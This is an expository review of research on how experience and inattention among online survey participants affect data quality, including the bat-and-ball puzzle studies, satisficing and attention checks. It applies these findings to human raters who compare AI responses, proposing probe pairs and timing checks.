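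The disease problem gave a clearer result. Participants choose between a safe and a risky response to an epidemic, and more of them choose the safe one when the question describes the same outcomes as lives saved rather than lives lost, which is called a framing effect. On Mechanical Turk, 74% chose the safe option in the lives-saved version and 41% in the lives-lost version. The rounded percentages were the same among workers who had never seen the problem, so familiarity with a question, even a famous one, does not always change the answer.

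Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson reached a different conclusion about framing in a much larger comparison, *Exposing Omitted Moderators* (2024). They ran five studies with more than 11,000 people from ten online panels and one student laboratory to learn why the same experiment gives a large effect in one panel and a small one in another. They proposed four moderators, meaning characteristics that change the size of an effect: reasoning ability, attentiveness, accumulated knowledge and experience. They measured experience by asking participants whether they had seen each experiment before.

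In the first study, the framing effect was three times as large on Prolific (0.96) as on Mechanical Turk (0.31). The default effect was larger on Mechanical Turk (0.76) than on Prolific (0.29). In that experiment, people decide whether to be organ donors on a form with one answer already selected. Mechanical Turk participants also had far more experience with the experiments, at 1.33 standard deviations above the average, while Prolific participants were almost exactly average. Across all the panels, greater experience went with smaller framing effects and larger default effects. The larger default effects are contrary to most earlier evidence, which suggests that experience weakens effects.

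The four moderators together reduced the average differences in answers between panels by 58%, and the differences in effect sizes by 29%. These figures do not show how much experience contributed on its own. Experience is also hard to separate from attentiveness, which Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues measured by response time, because a participant may answer quickly out of inattention or familiarity with the task.

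Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) dispute the size of the panel differences. In *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, they reanalysed the first study after removing everyone who had failed either of two attention checks, which cut the sample from 6,438 people to 4,037. They measured variation between panels with *H*, which equals 1 when results vary no more than chance would produce. *H* fell from 3.0 to 1.6 for the framing effect and from 2.3 to 1.4 for the default effect. A smaller sample lowers *H* by itself, but if the losses had been spread evenly across panels, *H* for the framing effect would have fallen only to about 2.5. Inattention therefore seems to explain a good part of the variation. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues had reported that their analysis held up without the inattentive participants, and some differences between panels remain in the reanalysis.

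Later data support a real difference between the two platforms. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025) again found a stronger framing effect on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk, and the difference remained under stricter exclusions. But the comparison did not isolate the effect of experience. Anyone who attributes the difference to experience also has to explain why Mechanical Turk workers who had seen the disease problem answered it like those who had not.

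### What might carry over to comparing AI responses

None of these experiments used preference labels, so what follows about raters is inference. The studies suggest four mechanisms: remembering another condition, guessing the study's purpose, practice and boredom. Each could affect a rater comparing two AI responses, but they would change the data in different ways.

Memory of another condition is probably the weakest of the four in ordinary preference work. A rater sees both responses at once, much as participants in the flanker task see both kinds of row, so there is no unseen condition to learn about later. The nearest equivalent is a prompt that reappears with new responses. A rater who once read a short, accurate answer about why bread fails to rise may judge two later answers against it, although neither the prompt nor the dataset mentions it. This risk would be greater in projects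 that sample many responses to a few prompts than in projects where prompts seldom repeat.

The same problem could affect trials of new instructions. Suppose a collector wants to know whether telling raters to value brevity changes their choices, and gives the old and new instructions to the same people a week apart. Raters may keep following some of the first instructions after they receive the second, which would make the change in instructions seem to matter less than it does. Giving each version to a separate group of raters who have seen neither would avoid this.

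Psychologists worry that professional participants work out what a study is about and give the answers they think the researcher wants. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* reports that similar results from other populations have eased this concern somewhat. The review by Stewart and colleagues also suggests that disguising a study's purpose may work less well on experts. Preference rating has a close equivalent. Raters have less to uncover, since the instructions tell them to choose the better response, but they may try to guess which response the reviewer will consider better or which one comes from the company's newest model. They have a financial reason to do so, and feedback on earlier work gives them clues. Successful guesses would shift the data in a particular direction, whereas in most of the experiments above experience only made an effect smaller.

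Practice would almost certainly make raters faster, as it did for participants in the experiments by Zwaan and colleagues, but it is much less certain that their choices would stay the same. In the flanker task, participants know exactly which letter to look at, and practice doesn't change the correct answer. Comparing AI responses requires much more judgment, so practice could make raters either more skilled or more reliant on shortcuts. Results from the economic games suggest that repeated play can change people's first reactions as well as speed them up, but those players knew how each choice affected their pay, while raters usually know this only roughly.

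Boredom is the least well studied of the four. Zwaan and colleagues asked participants after each session how interesting the experiment was and whether they had done their best, and the effects still appeared when participants repeated the experiment. But two short sessions in a week are a poor model of someone who compares responses all day for months. The effect on preference data would depend on what bored raters do. If 70% of careful raters prefer response A, and a fifth of all raters start choosing at random, A's share falls to 66%, which understates the preference for A but doesn't reverse it.

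Bored raters could also choose whatever the screen makes easiest. If the rating tool already has "A is slightly better" selected, some may leave it there. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found larger default effects among experienced participants, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although a form about organ donation is quite unlike a rating tool. Starting with nothing selected and randomising which response appears first is an easy precaution in any case.

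The biggest difference between the experiments and preference collection is how well more data can make up for the effects of earlier participation. Stewart and colleagues argue that a researcher can usually compensate for weaker effects by recruiting more people, and that the worst likely outcome is missing a real effect. They leave open whether repeated exposure can also create false effects. In preference collection, more labels would help against raters who choose at random, but not against a habit that experienced raters share.

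A collector can test whether experience creates such a habit by controlling how much work new raters do first. For example, the collector could randomly split 200 recruits into two equal groups and have one group complete 500 ordinary comparisons while the other does none. Everyone then judges the same 50 pairs, each with one longer and one shorter response of similar quality. If raters' underlying tendency to choose the longer response has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this design has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 5 points. The collector should also invite back the people who quit during the 500 comparisons and pay them to judge the final pairs. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could still be due to who quit.

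## Detecting remembered answers

Giving new recruits different amounts of work shows whether the work creates a habit, but not whether raters who already have years of experience read each item or answer from memory. Psychologists faced the same problem with the cognitive reflection test, a set of three puzzles that most experienced Mechanical Turk workers said they had seen before. One solution was to change a puzzle slightly and look for people who still gave the answer to the original.

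### The bat-and-ball problem

In the best known of the three puzzles, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, the bat costs $x + 1.00$, so

$$x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2x = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.05$$

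and the ball costs 5 cents.

Shane Frederick, who published the test in 2005, wanted to measure whether people stop to check the first answer that comes to mind. Someone who has seen the puzzle before may type "5 cents" from memory, giving the researcher the same correct answer as someone who worked it out.

Changing one word in the question can separate people who remember the answer from people who work it out. Suppose the question asks for the price of the bat instead of the ball. Someone who reads it and does the calculation answers $1.05, while someone who recognises the puzzle and stops reading answers 5 cents. Few people would get 5 cents by trying to answer the new question, since the bat costs a dollar more than the ball.

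### Four versions of one puzzle

In 2016, Woike randomly assigned 1,966 Mechanical Turk participants to one of four versions of the puzzle. One was the original, and another asked for the price of the bat instead of the ball. The "trivial" version stated that the bat cost $1.00, so the tempting answer of 10 cents was correct. The "transformed" version kept the structure but used a golden bat and a golden ball that cost $5,000 together, with the bat costing $4,000 more than the ball.

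| Version | Correct answer | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 cents | 10 cents (53.2%), 5 cents (43.5%) |
| Trivial | 10 cents | 10 cents (83.5%), 5 cents (13.3%) |
| Price of the bat | $1.05 | 10 cents (38.6%), $1.05 (20.7%), 5 cents (18.2%), $1.00 (18.0%) |
| Transformed | $500 | $1,000 (57.8%), $500 (36.6%) |

The trivial version gives the clearest evidence of memory. It needs only a simple subtraction, and in earlier studies 98% or 99% of participants solved similar problems. Yet 13.3% of Woike's participants, about 64 people, answered 5 cents, which is the correct answer to the original problem. They also answered slightly faster than those who gave the correct answer, although working out 5 cents should take longer.

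These 64 people reported having completed far more tasks than those who answered correctly (*d* = 0.8 on a logarithmic scale). More experienced participants tended to do better on the original puzzle but worse on the trivial version.

Some of the 64 may have read the question closely. Three participants who saw the trivial version pointed out that it was probably supposed to say "more". Anyone who thought the change was a typo might have answered the question they thought Woike meant to ask. That would still be an effect of experience, but it would differ from failing to read the question.

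When the question asked for the price of the bat, 57% of participants gave one of the usual answers for the ball. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate who missed the change. About 43.5% of people correctly answer 5 cents to the original question, and 18.2% gave that answer for the bat, so about four in ten of those who would have solved the original missed the changed word. By the same calculation, about seven in ten of those who would have answered 10 cents missed it. Woike concludes that people who reflect more are also more likely to notice that a question has changed.

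These people may not all have been remembering an answer. A newcomer could work out the price of the ball and forget that the question was about the bat. People who gave the ball's price were faster by about 0.4 standard deviations, but this could be because they skipped a step in the calculation. Those who answered 5 cents had completed more tasks than those who answered $1.05, which suggests that they remembered the answer. The difference in experience between those who answered 10 cents and those who answered $1.00 was small enough to be due to chance. Showing this version to people who had rarely met the puzzle would have helped to separate memory from misreading, but Woike's comparison panel saw only the original.

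On the transformed version, 36.6% of participants found the correct answer, $500, which they could not have memorised. This was not far below the 43.5% who solved the original, and it shows that many participants had learned more than the original answer. Participants who solved the original had completed clearly more tasks than those who gave the tempting answer (*d* = 0.32). On the transformed version, this difference was much smaller (*d* = 0.11) and could have been due to chance.

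Response times also returned to the expected pattern. People should give the tempting answer faster than the correct one, because checking takes time. They did so by 0.39 standard deviations on the transformed version but only 0.1 on the original, probably because many remembered the correct answer and no longer needed to check.

Woike also compared the original puzzle with results from Qualtrics, a commercial survey panel where participants had probably met it less often. Only 11.7% of 1,238 people solved it there in 2018, compared with 43.5% on Mechanical Turk. (The paper's abstract says that Mechanical Turk participants did no better, but the figures in the body contradict this.) Memorised answers can't explain the whole gap, since Mechanical Turk participants solved the unfamiliar transformed version three times as often as the Qualtrics panel solved the original. The Mechanical Turk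 participants may have learned the method from earlier versions or been better at such puzzles from the start.

In a later study, Woike asked 1,011 Mechanical Turk participants what they remembered about the puzzle. Of the 658 who had seen it before, 27.5% said they had memorised the answer and 62.7% a way of calculating it. But about a third of those who had memorised an answer had the wrong one, 10 cents. Only 5.3% of those who had seen the puzzle had ever received feedback, so most had no easy way to discover the mistake.

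### Why the scores still predict

Other researchers had already warned that familiarity might ruin the test. Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, reported that online volunteers who had seen at least one of the puzzles averaged 2.36 correct answers out of 3, compared with 1.48 for the rest. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, also found higher scores among the 44% of their 2,272 participants who knew such puzzles. But those participants were younger and better educated, so exposure may not have caused the whole difference.

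The test can still be useful when experienced participants score higher. Psychologists mainly use it to predict other things about people, such as their skill with numbers or their religious beliefs. Bialek and Pennycook (2017), in *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures*, checked whether it still predicted such things among people who had seen it before, using six studies with about 2,500 participants. Those who remembered seeing the puzzles solved 55% of them, compared with 34% for the others. But none of the test's correlations with 17 other measures was significantly weaker among experienced participants, and three were stronger. The studies relied on people's memory of earlier exposure, and in the studies that recorded the number of exposures, most experienced participants had seen the test only one to three times.

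Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, avoided relying on memory by tracking 14,053 Mechanical Turk workers, some of whom took the test as many as 25 times. Scores rose by an average of only 0.024 puzzles each time, whereas self-reports had suggested a total gain of 0.829. The estimates differ mainly because people who are good at the puzzles are also better at remembering them. Among workers who had definitely seen all three puzzles before, those who remembered none averaged 1.10 correct answers and those who remembered all three averaged 1.97. Comparisons like Haigh's therefore probably exaggerate the effect of exposure.

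Many of these workers had probably taken the test elsewhere before the tracking began, so the average could leave out some of their early learning. But even among 206 probable newcomers who took the test twice, the average rose only from 1.17 to 1.28.

When people saw the bat-and-ball problem again, 89% of those who had given the tempting wrong answer and 92% of those who had answered correctly gave the same answer as before. Workers who took the test at least seven times typically spent 27 seconds on it the first time and 11 seconds the seventh. The faster times are consistent with remembering the answers, but the scores remained informative. In a group of 1,407 workers, results on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, had a correlation of 0.38 with the first score and 0.36 with the last.

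*Performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test is stable across time* (Stagnaro, Pennycook and Rand, 2018) found the same stability in 3,302 people who had taken the test at least twice, typically about seven months apart. The correlation between their first and last scores was 0.81. First scores also predicted belief in God almost as well on the later occasion (r = −0.20) as on the same occasion (r = −0.21).

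These findings are compatible with Woike's. If everyone who once solved the bat-and-ball problem remembered "5 cents", everyone who failed it remembered "10 cents", and nobody read it again, their scores would stay the same and predict exam results as well as before. But if they were then given the trivial version, everyone who remembered "5 cents" would get it wrong. The original scores would still be a good measure of how people once reasoned, but not of whether they were now reading the question.

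People who improve tend to be those who reflect more. Among workers who first missed the bat-and-ball problem, Meyer and colleagues found that 22% of those who had solved both other puzzles got it right on the third attempt, compared with 8% of those who had solved neither. Improvement came almost entirely from people who kept spending time on the test, and it carried over to puzzles with different numbers. This kind of learning changes scores but doesn't make them much less predictive.

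Researchers disagree about how much experience with a puzzle helps people solve altered versions of it. Woike cites an earlier study in which experienced workers did better on the original puzzles but not on altered ones, which suggests that they had learned only the answers. In Woike's own second study, 700 participants took both the original test and a transformed one. Their scores on the two tests were closely correlated (0.84), but they averaged somewhat more correct answers on the original (1.93 compared with 1.60), and experience was more closely related to the original scores. The original test therefore measured mostly skill, but also some memorisation.

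Stable scores are only partly reassuring for preference data. A psychologist uses the test to learn what kind of thinker someone is, so a remembered answer can still be useful. A developer needs a judgment about a particular pair of responses, and if a rater reasons well but doesn't read the pair, the label contains no information about which response is better.

The evidence applies more directly to the tests that companies use to select raters, but it may understate how much people improve on them with repetition. The tiny gains that Meyer and colleagues measured came mostly without feedback or a reward for improvement. They also told 1,298 workers that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again, and those workers solved an average of 0.40 more puzzles when they returned months later. The paper cites a review of tests used in education and hiring, where the gain from each retake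 was about ten times the tiny gains found without feedback. A test that decides who gets work is probably more like those tests than like an unpaid puzzle in a survey.

Companies can reduce this risk by changing the questions. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) tested 4,407 people on eight reworded or new puzzles. In one, about a drill and a hammer that cost $330 together, 67% of participants still gave the tempting wrong answer. The new test predicted people's beliefs and their choices about money better than an equally difficult mathematics test, so changing familiar questions doesn't necessarily make them less useful.

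### Building a probe pair

Altering a familiar item so that skill and habit lead to different answers could also work for preference ratings, though this is an inference from evidence on arithmetic puzzles. Raters would compare a probe pair, two responses designed so that a shortcut and a careful reading lead to different choices.

Suppose a collector suspects that raters choose the longer response without reading it. A user has 300 grams of rice, wants to cook it in one and a half times its weight in water, and asks how much water to use. The answer is 450 grams. Response A gives this amount in one sentence. Response B does the same, then adds two paragraphs about rinsing and resting the rice.

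The collector starts with an ordinary pair in which B, the longer response, gives the correct amount and A incorrectly says 400 grams. A careful rater chooses B, but so does a rater who always picks the longer response. The collector turns this into a probe pair by swapping the two numbers and leaving every other word unchanged. The careful rater now chooses A, while the rater who picks by length still chooses B.

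A rater who chooses B might instead have read both responses and made an arithmetic mistake. The collector can check for this with another version in which both responses are one sentence long.

| Version | Response A | Response B | Careful reading | Choosing the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | One sentence, 400 g | Three paragraphs, 450 g | B | B |
| Probe pair | One sentence, 450 g | Three paragraphs, 400 g | A | B |
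| Equal length | One sentence, 450 g | One sentence, 400 g | A | No preference |

Raters who do well on equal-length pairs but badly on probe pairs probably have the skill but are relying on length instead. Each version a rater sees should have different foods and amounts and a randomised response order, so that one version doesn't reveal the answer to the next.

The results also give an estimate of how common the shortcut is. Suppose that raters choose the longer response without reading in a fraction $s$ of pairs. In the rest, they read both responses and choose correctly with probability $q$. The expected proportions of correct choices are

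$$P_{\text{ordinary}} = s + (1-s)q \qquad P_{\text{probe}} = (1-s)q$$

and subtracting one from the other leaves $s$. If raters are right on 90% of ordinary pairs and 60% of probe pairs, they use the shortcut about 30% of the time. When they do read, they are right in 0.60/0.70, or about 86%, of cases. On equal-length pairs they should also score about 86% if they read when length gives no clue, but only 75% if they guess instead.

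This calculation assumes the error is equally easy to find in both responses, so the amount belongs in the first sentence. It also doesn't show where the shortcut came from. Some people may prefer longer responses from their first day, so the collector should compare the estimate for new and experienced raters, much as Woike compared people's task histories. Even then, a difference could reflect who stayed on the project rather than what they learned there.

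The wrong number should look like an ordinary chatbot mistake. Woike's three correspondents show what can happen when an alteration looks like the researcher's own error. Probe pairs should also be rare enough that raters don't start looking for them. A 2026 language study, *Working memory and vocabulary knowledge sustain activation of the literal meaning of metaphors during sentence comprehension*, mixed six trick questions with four straightforward ones for this reason. It also asked participants whether they had seen each question before, so that the researchers could leave out familiar ones.

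Raters will also come to recognize a probe pair they see repeatedly. Woike recommends writing puzzles as templates, with a fixed structure and many possible sets of numbers, and a collector could do the same with the rice question. Choices on probe pairs should stay out of the training data, since some raters will have preferred a response the collector deliberately made wrong.

### How far the comparison holds

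Most preference tasks have no answer to memorise. Raters seldom see the same two responses again, so they carry over a rule from earlier work, such as picking the longer response. The collector has to guess the rule before building a probe pair to detect it. A pair that tests for length will not expose a rater who always picks the more confident response.

A wrong choice between two responses is also much weaker evidence than a wrong number. Someone who answers 5 cents for the price of a bat has almost certainly confused it with the ball, but someone who chooses the wrong response about rice may have followed a shortcut, misread a number or guessed, and a guesser will choose the longer response half the time. One failed probe pair is therefore weak evidence about an individual rater.

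The rice question has a correct answer, but a rater might still reasonably decide that good cooking advice matters more than 50 grams of water. Probe pairs therefore need an error that the instructions clearly treat as decisive, and the collector should confirm that several careful readers all choose the same response. This limits what the method can test, because many real prompts have no correct answer. Raters may check numbers closely but still fall back on length when they compare two poems, and probe pairs of this kind wouldn't detect that.

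A rater's final choice also doesn't fully reveal how they reached it. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, a 2023 study, Prolific participants thought aloud while answering a word-puzzle version of the cognitive reflection test. Some gave correct answers without reflecting, and others reflected and still gave the tempting wrong answer. Asking a few raters to think aloud as they compare probe pairs would help a collector tell a shortcut from a mistake made after reflection.

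The closest parallel to the bat-and-ball problem is the gold pair, which a developer uses to check raters against an answer chosen in advance. If a project reuses the same gold pairs for months, raters can memorise the expected choices or learn them from one another. To detect this, the developer can use Woike's method almost unchanged, swapping the detail that makes one response better and checking who still chooses the old answer.

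## Separating low effort from long experience

A rater who chooses the longer response on a probe pair may have learned that longer responses usually win, or may not have read either one. Both explanations produce the same label but call for different remedies. Survey researchers have studied low effort for more than thirty years and know a good deal about when it happens and what signs it leaves. Their findings come from questionnaires rather than preference labels, so applying them to raters is an inference.

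### When people cut corners

The standard theory of satisficing comes from a 1991 paper by the psychologist Jon Krosnick. *Response Quality in Nonprobability and Probability-based Online Panels* (Cornesse and Blom, 2020) explains and tests this theory. To answer carefully, a participant has to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgment and turn it into one of the answers on offer. In weak satisficing, people take all four steps, but superficially. They may skip the instructions or settle for the first option that roughly fits. In strong satisficing, they leave steps out and give an answer that merely looks reasonable, such as "don't know" or the same point on the scale for every item. Most behaviour falls somewhere between full effort and none, and the same person can become less thorough as a questionnaire goes on.

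In Krosnick's theory, satisficing is more likely when the task is difficult, when the person has less ability to do it, and when they have less motivation to do it well. In preference work, comparing two long responses about tax law would be a difficult task. A rater who knows nothing about tax has less ability to judge them, and one who earns the same for a quick guess as for a careful judgment may have little motivation.

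Long experience could push these conditions in opposite directions. Krosnick counts practice in thinking about a topic as part of ability, so a rater who has compared 5,000 responses should find the work easier and have less reason to satisfice. But the same rater may also be bored. The theory therefore doesn't predict that veterans satisfice more than newcomers.

Cornesse and Blom gave one questionnaire to ten German panels. Seven were commercial panels that people had joined online, and three had recruited their members by random sampling. The researchers expected members of the commercial panels to care more about money and so make less effort. These members did straightline more (give the same or nearly the same answer to every item in a grid). But they were not consistently more likely to skip questions or answer "don't know", and moving the visual midpoint of a scale had no significant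 effect on either group. The study compared methods of recruitment, not tenure, so it can't show whether people make less effort as they gain experience.

### The same signs in a comparison

Most signs of satisficing have a rough equivalent when a rater compares two responses, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign in a survey | Closest equivalent in preference rating | Innocent explanation |
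|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Choosing the response shown first without weighing the other | The first response was better |
| Choosing the midpoint | Calling the pair a tie | The responses are equally good |
| Answering "don't know" | Skipping the pair | The rater lacks the knowledge to judge it |
| Straightlining | Clicking the same side for pair after pair | Chance |
| Speeding | Choosing before there was time to read both | One response has an obvious error near the start |

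The first sign is the easiest to measure, provided that the rating tool randomises which response appears first. Suppose a rater takes the first response without weighing the second in a fraction $s$ of pairs, and judges the others on their merits. Half of the better responses will appear first, so the rater should choose the first response in this proportion of pairs:

$$P_{\text{first}} = s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

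A rater who chooses the first response 58% of the time is choosing it automatically in about 16% of pairs, assuming their other choices split evenly between the two positions. Over 1,000 pairs, chance alone would rarely move the figure more than 3 points from 50%. This fault mostly adds noise when the order is random, but it would systematically favour the newest model if the tool always showed that model's response first.

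Straightlining is harder to judge, because long runs become more likely as a rater does more work. If each side is equally likely to hold the better response, a careful rater has about a 1% chance of choosing the same side 12 times in a row at some point in 50 pairs, and about a 21% chance in 1,000 pairs. A rule that flags every run of 12 would wrongly flag many careful veterans only because they had completed more comparisons.

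Minimum completion times can also be unfair to experienced raters. In *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021) estimated how long their survey should take, assuming a reading speed of 200 words a minute and 7.5 seconds per question, and failed anyone who took less than 70% of that time. At that reading speed, a 50-word prompt with two 300-word responses takes 195 seconds to read, so the minimum would be about 137 seconds. Someone who reads every word at 300 words a minute needs only 130 seconds and would fail. Another rater could read slowly, choose the longer response out of habit and pass.

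A collector can set a fairer limit by comparing each rater's time with that rater's usual time on pairs of similar length. Even then, a very fast choice is stronger evidence of low effort than a slow one is of care. Nobody can read 650 words in ten seconds, but a rater who takes four minutes may have just left the window open.

### Do professionals give worse answers?

Most research on professional participants relies on what they say about themselves. *Survey Professionalism* (Clemm von Hohenberg, Ventura and colleagues, 2024) instead used up to two or three months of browsing history that each participant shared. Its three American samples, from 2018 and 2019, included 707 people recruited through Facebook advertisements, 2,222 from Lucid, which supplies participants from other companies' panels, and 957 from YouGov. The researchers counted visits to survey sites, including those to sign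 up, find surveys or collect rewards. Under their main definition, a professional averaged more than 100 such visits per day they were online.

By this definition, professionals made up 34.7% of the Lucid sample, 7.6% of the YouGov sample and 1.7% of the Facebook sample. Under the broadest definition, these shares were 71.4%, 16.6% and 11.9%. The Lucid figures are uncertain because only about 16% of the people who started that study shared their data, even though they could earn up to $25 for it. If professionals were more willing to share, their true share of the sample under the main definition could be nearer 20%.

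The median professional took 6.9% less time to finish the survey than the median non-professional on Lucid, 13.4% less on Facebook and 18.7% less on YouGov. Professionals also straightlined more often in all three samples, but the difference was statistically significant only on YouGov and only under one definition of a professional.

The most informative test measured how stable people's answers were. Participants answered many of the same questions in two waves of each survey, and the researchers checked whether professionals' second answers were harder to predict from their first. If someone clicks at random, their second answers should be very hard to predict. Across dozens of questions in each sample, professionals' answers were no less stable than other people's, and Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues conclude that professionals answered at least as attentively. Most of this evidence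 comes from the Lucid sample, which had several hundred professionals. The Facebook sample had only about a dozen by the main definition of a professional.

This is fairly good evidence that professionals don't answer carelessly, at least in political surveys. It is weaker evidence that they don't answer out of habit, because habitual answers can also be stable.

The researchers were more worried about repeated attempts to take the same questionnaire. They counted a return to the same questionnaire address after at least an hour as an attempt. By that measure, 71.5% of people in the Lucid sample, 26.7% in the Facebook sample and 15.3% in the YouGov sample had tried at least once. Professionals did this far more often. On YouGov, 69.2% of them had tried it, compared with 8.2% of the others. Professionals open more questionnaires and so have more chances to repeat one, but they also tried to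 repeat a larger share of those they opened. The researchers couldn't tell from the records how many attempts succeeded, and some people may only have been returning to finish.

If one person joined a preference data project under two accounts, the collector would count them as two raters and could mistake that person's consistency for agreement between two people.

*Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* (2026) is a larger and more recent comparison, with 13,053 participants. It measured attention, effort, honesty, speeding and dropout, as well as how many studies people had taken and how often they took them. The abstract reports substantial differences between the samples on every dimension, but not how experience related to response quality. According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, professionals had higher response validity. The summary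 gives no figure for the difference, so this is only tentative evidence that professionals give better data.

Even if the relationship is real, experience may not be the cause. According to the summary, the professionals were mainly in the less demographically representative samples. In most of those samples, fewer than 10% of people answered on a phone, compared with about 70% on Lucid and Forthright, and the summary suggests phone use as one reason for lower quality. Professionals were therefore more likely to be using a computer, which may have helped them pay attention. The quality index also included seven attention checks, which people who take many studies may have learned to recognise.

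The pattern on Lucid is a little surprising, since the browsing study found by far the most professionals there. But the two studies were several years apart and measured professionalism differently.

Comparisons between platforms also offer little evidence of a simple link between experience and carelessness. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, participants from both Mechanical Turk and CloudResearch reported taking many surveys, but only those from CloudResearch were among the most likely to pass attention checks and follow instructions. How a platform selects its participants probably matters more than how many surveys they have taken.

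### What an approval rating misses

Data collectors often look for experienced workers with high approval ratings, which are a sign of good work. The Psychonomic Society's *High quality MTurk data* describes an earlier study that supported this practice. Researchers recruited Mechanical Turk workers with ratings above and below 95% and gave attention checks to two-thirds of each group. The workers with high ratings produced good data even without the checks.

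Later results were much less encouraging. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, ran two studies with about 4,000 participants in total. They scored each person on attention, understanding of instructions and honesty. To measure honesty, they paid a small bonus for each puzzle people said they had solved, and included one with no solution.

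The second study required all participants to have an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 100 previous submissions. Those recruited directly through Mechanical Turk scored 4.55 out of 7 on average, while those recruited through CloudResearch scored 5.78. Both groups came from the same pool of workers, but CloudResearch had also blocked workers it considered low quality, which seems to explain the difference.

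The paper's abstract says that approval ratings did not predict quality, which is slightly too strong because people with higher ratings did score higher in the second study. But in the first study, the median rating was 98% on all three platforms where the researchers asked about it, so ratings could do little to distinguish good participants from bad ones. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points to a likely reason for the high ratings. Academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, so careless participants may seldom have their work rejected.

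Patterns of use were more informative, but more experience was not consistently linked to better or worse data. In the first study, participants who spent more hours on the site gave better data on Mechanical Turk but worse data on Prolific. People who called a site their main source of income generally scored lower. The lowest scores came from Mechanical Turk participants who said it was their main source of income but spent few hours there. The second study found the same low-scoring group on Mechanical Turk, but neither hours nor income source predicted quality on Prolific or CloudResearch.

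Peer and colleagues suggest that people in this group try to earn as much as possible from each study by paying less attention and cheating more. A simpler explanation is that some participants may have clicked at random, reporting that a site was their main source of income and that they spent few hours on it, without either answer being true. The apparent pattern of use would then come from careless answers. Platform records of hours and earnings could distinguish these explanations, but the study relied on self-reports.

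Three of the paper's five authors worked for Prolific, which came out well in both studies. *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) raised this point about an earlier version of the paper. The affiliation matters most for the comparisons between companies and less for differences among workers on Mechanical Turk. A technical error also affected one of the honesty questions in the second study, which makes that study's overall scores less reliable.

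Saravanos and colleagues tested 564 highly rated workers on Mechanical Turk. All had the Masters qualification, an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, and their pay came to more than $22 an hour. Even so, 126 of them (22%) failed at least one attention check.

This figure probably overstates how many were careless. Ninety-four people failed the "honesty check", which asked whether they had paid enough attention and made enough effort for the researchers to use their answers. They had to choose "strongly agree" both times, so a modest person who chose "agree" failed. Only 31 people failed the logic check, which included a statement about whether they had ever drunk water, and 27 failed the time check. At most 52 people, or about 9%, failed either of these two checks, since at least six failed both. The study shows that a long history and a high rating don't guarantee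 attention, but without newcomers for comparison, it can't show whether experience reduced it.

### Attention checks and the people who know them

Attention checks are a particular problem with veterans, who can learn to recognise them. One common version puts a long block of instructions before an ordinary question, such as which sports the participant plays. A sentence in the block tells participants to ignore the question and type "I read the instructions" in a box. Anyone who has seen this before may look for the box and skip the rest. Mind Hacks' *Are online experiment participants paying attention?* (2015) warned that if participants adapted to such checks, studies that used them to measure attention might be unreliable.

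Two psychologists tested this possibility by comparing Mechanical Turk workers with American students who also took part online. On the check about sports, 95% of the workers and 39% of the students passed. The researchers then wrote a new check about personality traits, which 96% of the workers and 26% of the students passed. The workers therefore had not simply memorised an answer about sports. But they could have recognised the format, because the new check still had a long block of text and a box to type in.

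A third study removed both clues. A short introduction to some demographic questions told participants to tick the first two options in the next question, which listed political parties. Only 25.5% of the workers and 2.2% of the students passed. The workers still did better, which suggests that they read more carefully. Their pass rate was far lower than before, which would make sense if many had relied on the format. But the students also did much worse, so the new check may have been harder.

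The same study included a question that did not look like an attention check. Participants imagined being on a beach and said how much they would pay for a cold drink, which came from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. People usually offer more when the drink comes from the resort, if they notice the difference in wording. The effect was larger among the workers, which is further evidence that they were paying attention.

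These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of tenure. The workers were older, earned money and needed a good reputation to get more work, while the students took part for course credit. All the workers had at least 100 approved tasks. The comparison by Robinson and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to a direct test. Their newcomers passed the checks clearly less often than the standard sample in only one of two studies, and that difference could reflect less care or less familiarity with the checks.

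Results from Peer and colleagues suggest that a familiar check can overstate how well participants are following a study. In their first study, Mechanical Turk participants did as well as Prolific participants on an obvious check that asked them to enter particular numbers. But when asked to summarise instructions in their own words, only about half of the Mechanical Turk participants showed they had understood, compared with 82% on Prolific. Peer and colleagues suggest that people with more experience on Mechanical Turk may be better at spotting checks. Summarising also requires language skills, however, so recognising checks may not explain the whole difference.

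A simple calculation shows why recognition makes a check less useful. Suppose that 80% of both newcomers and veterans are reading carefully, and that 95% of careful readers pass. Let $g$ be the proportion of careless raters who also pass. Then the chance that a rater who passed was careful is

$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.95}{0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times g}$$

If 20% of careless newcomers pass an attention check but 80% of careless veterans pass because they recognise the format, a pass is weaker evidence of attention from a veteran than from a newcomer.

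| | Newcomers | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Careful before the check | 80% | 80% |
| Careful, given a pass | 95% | 83% |
| Careful, given a failure | 20% | 50% |

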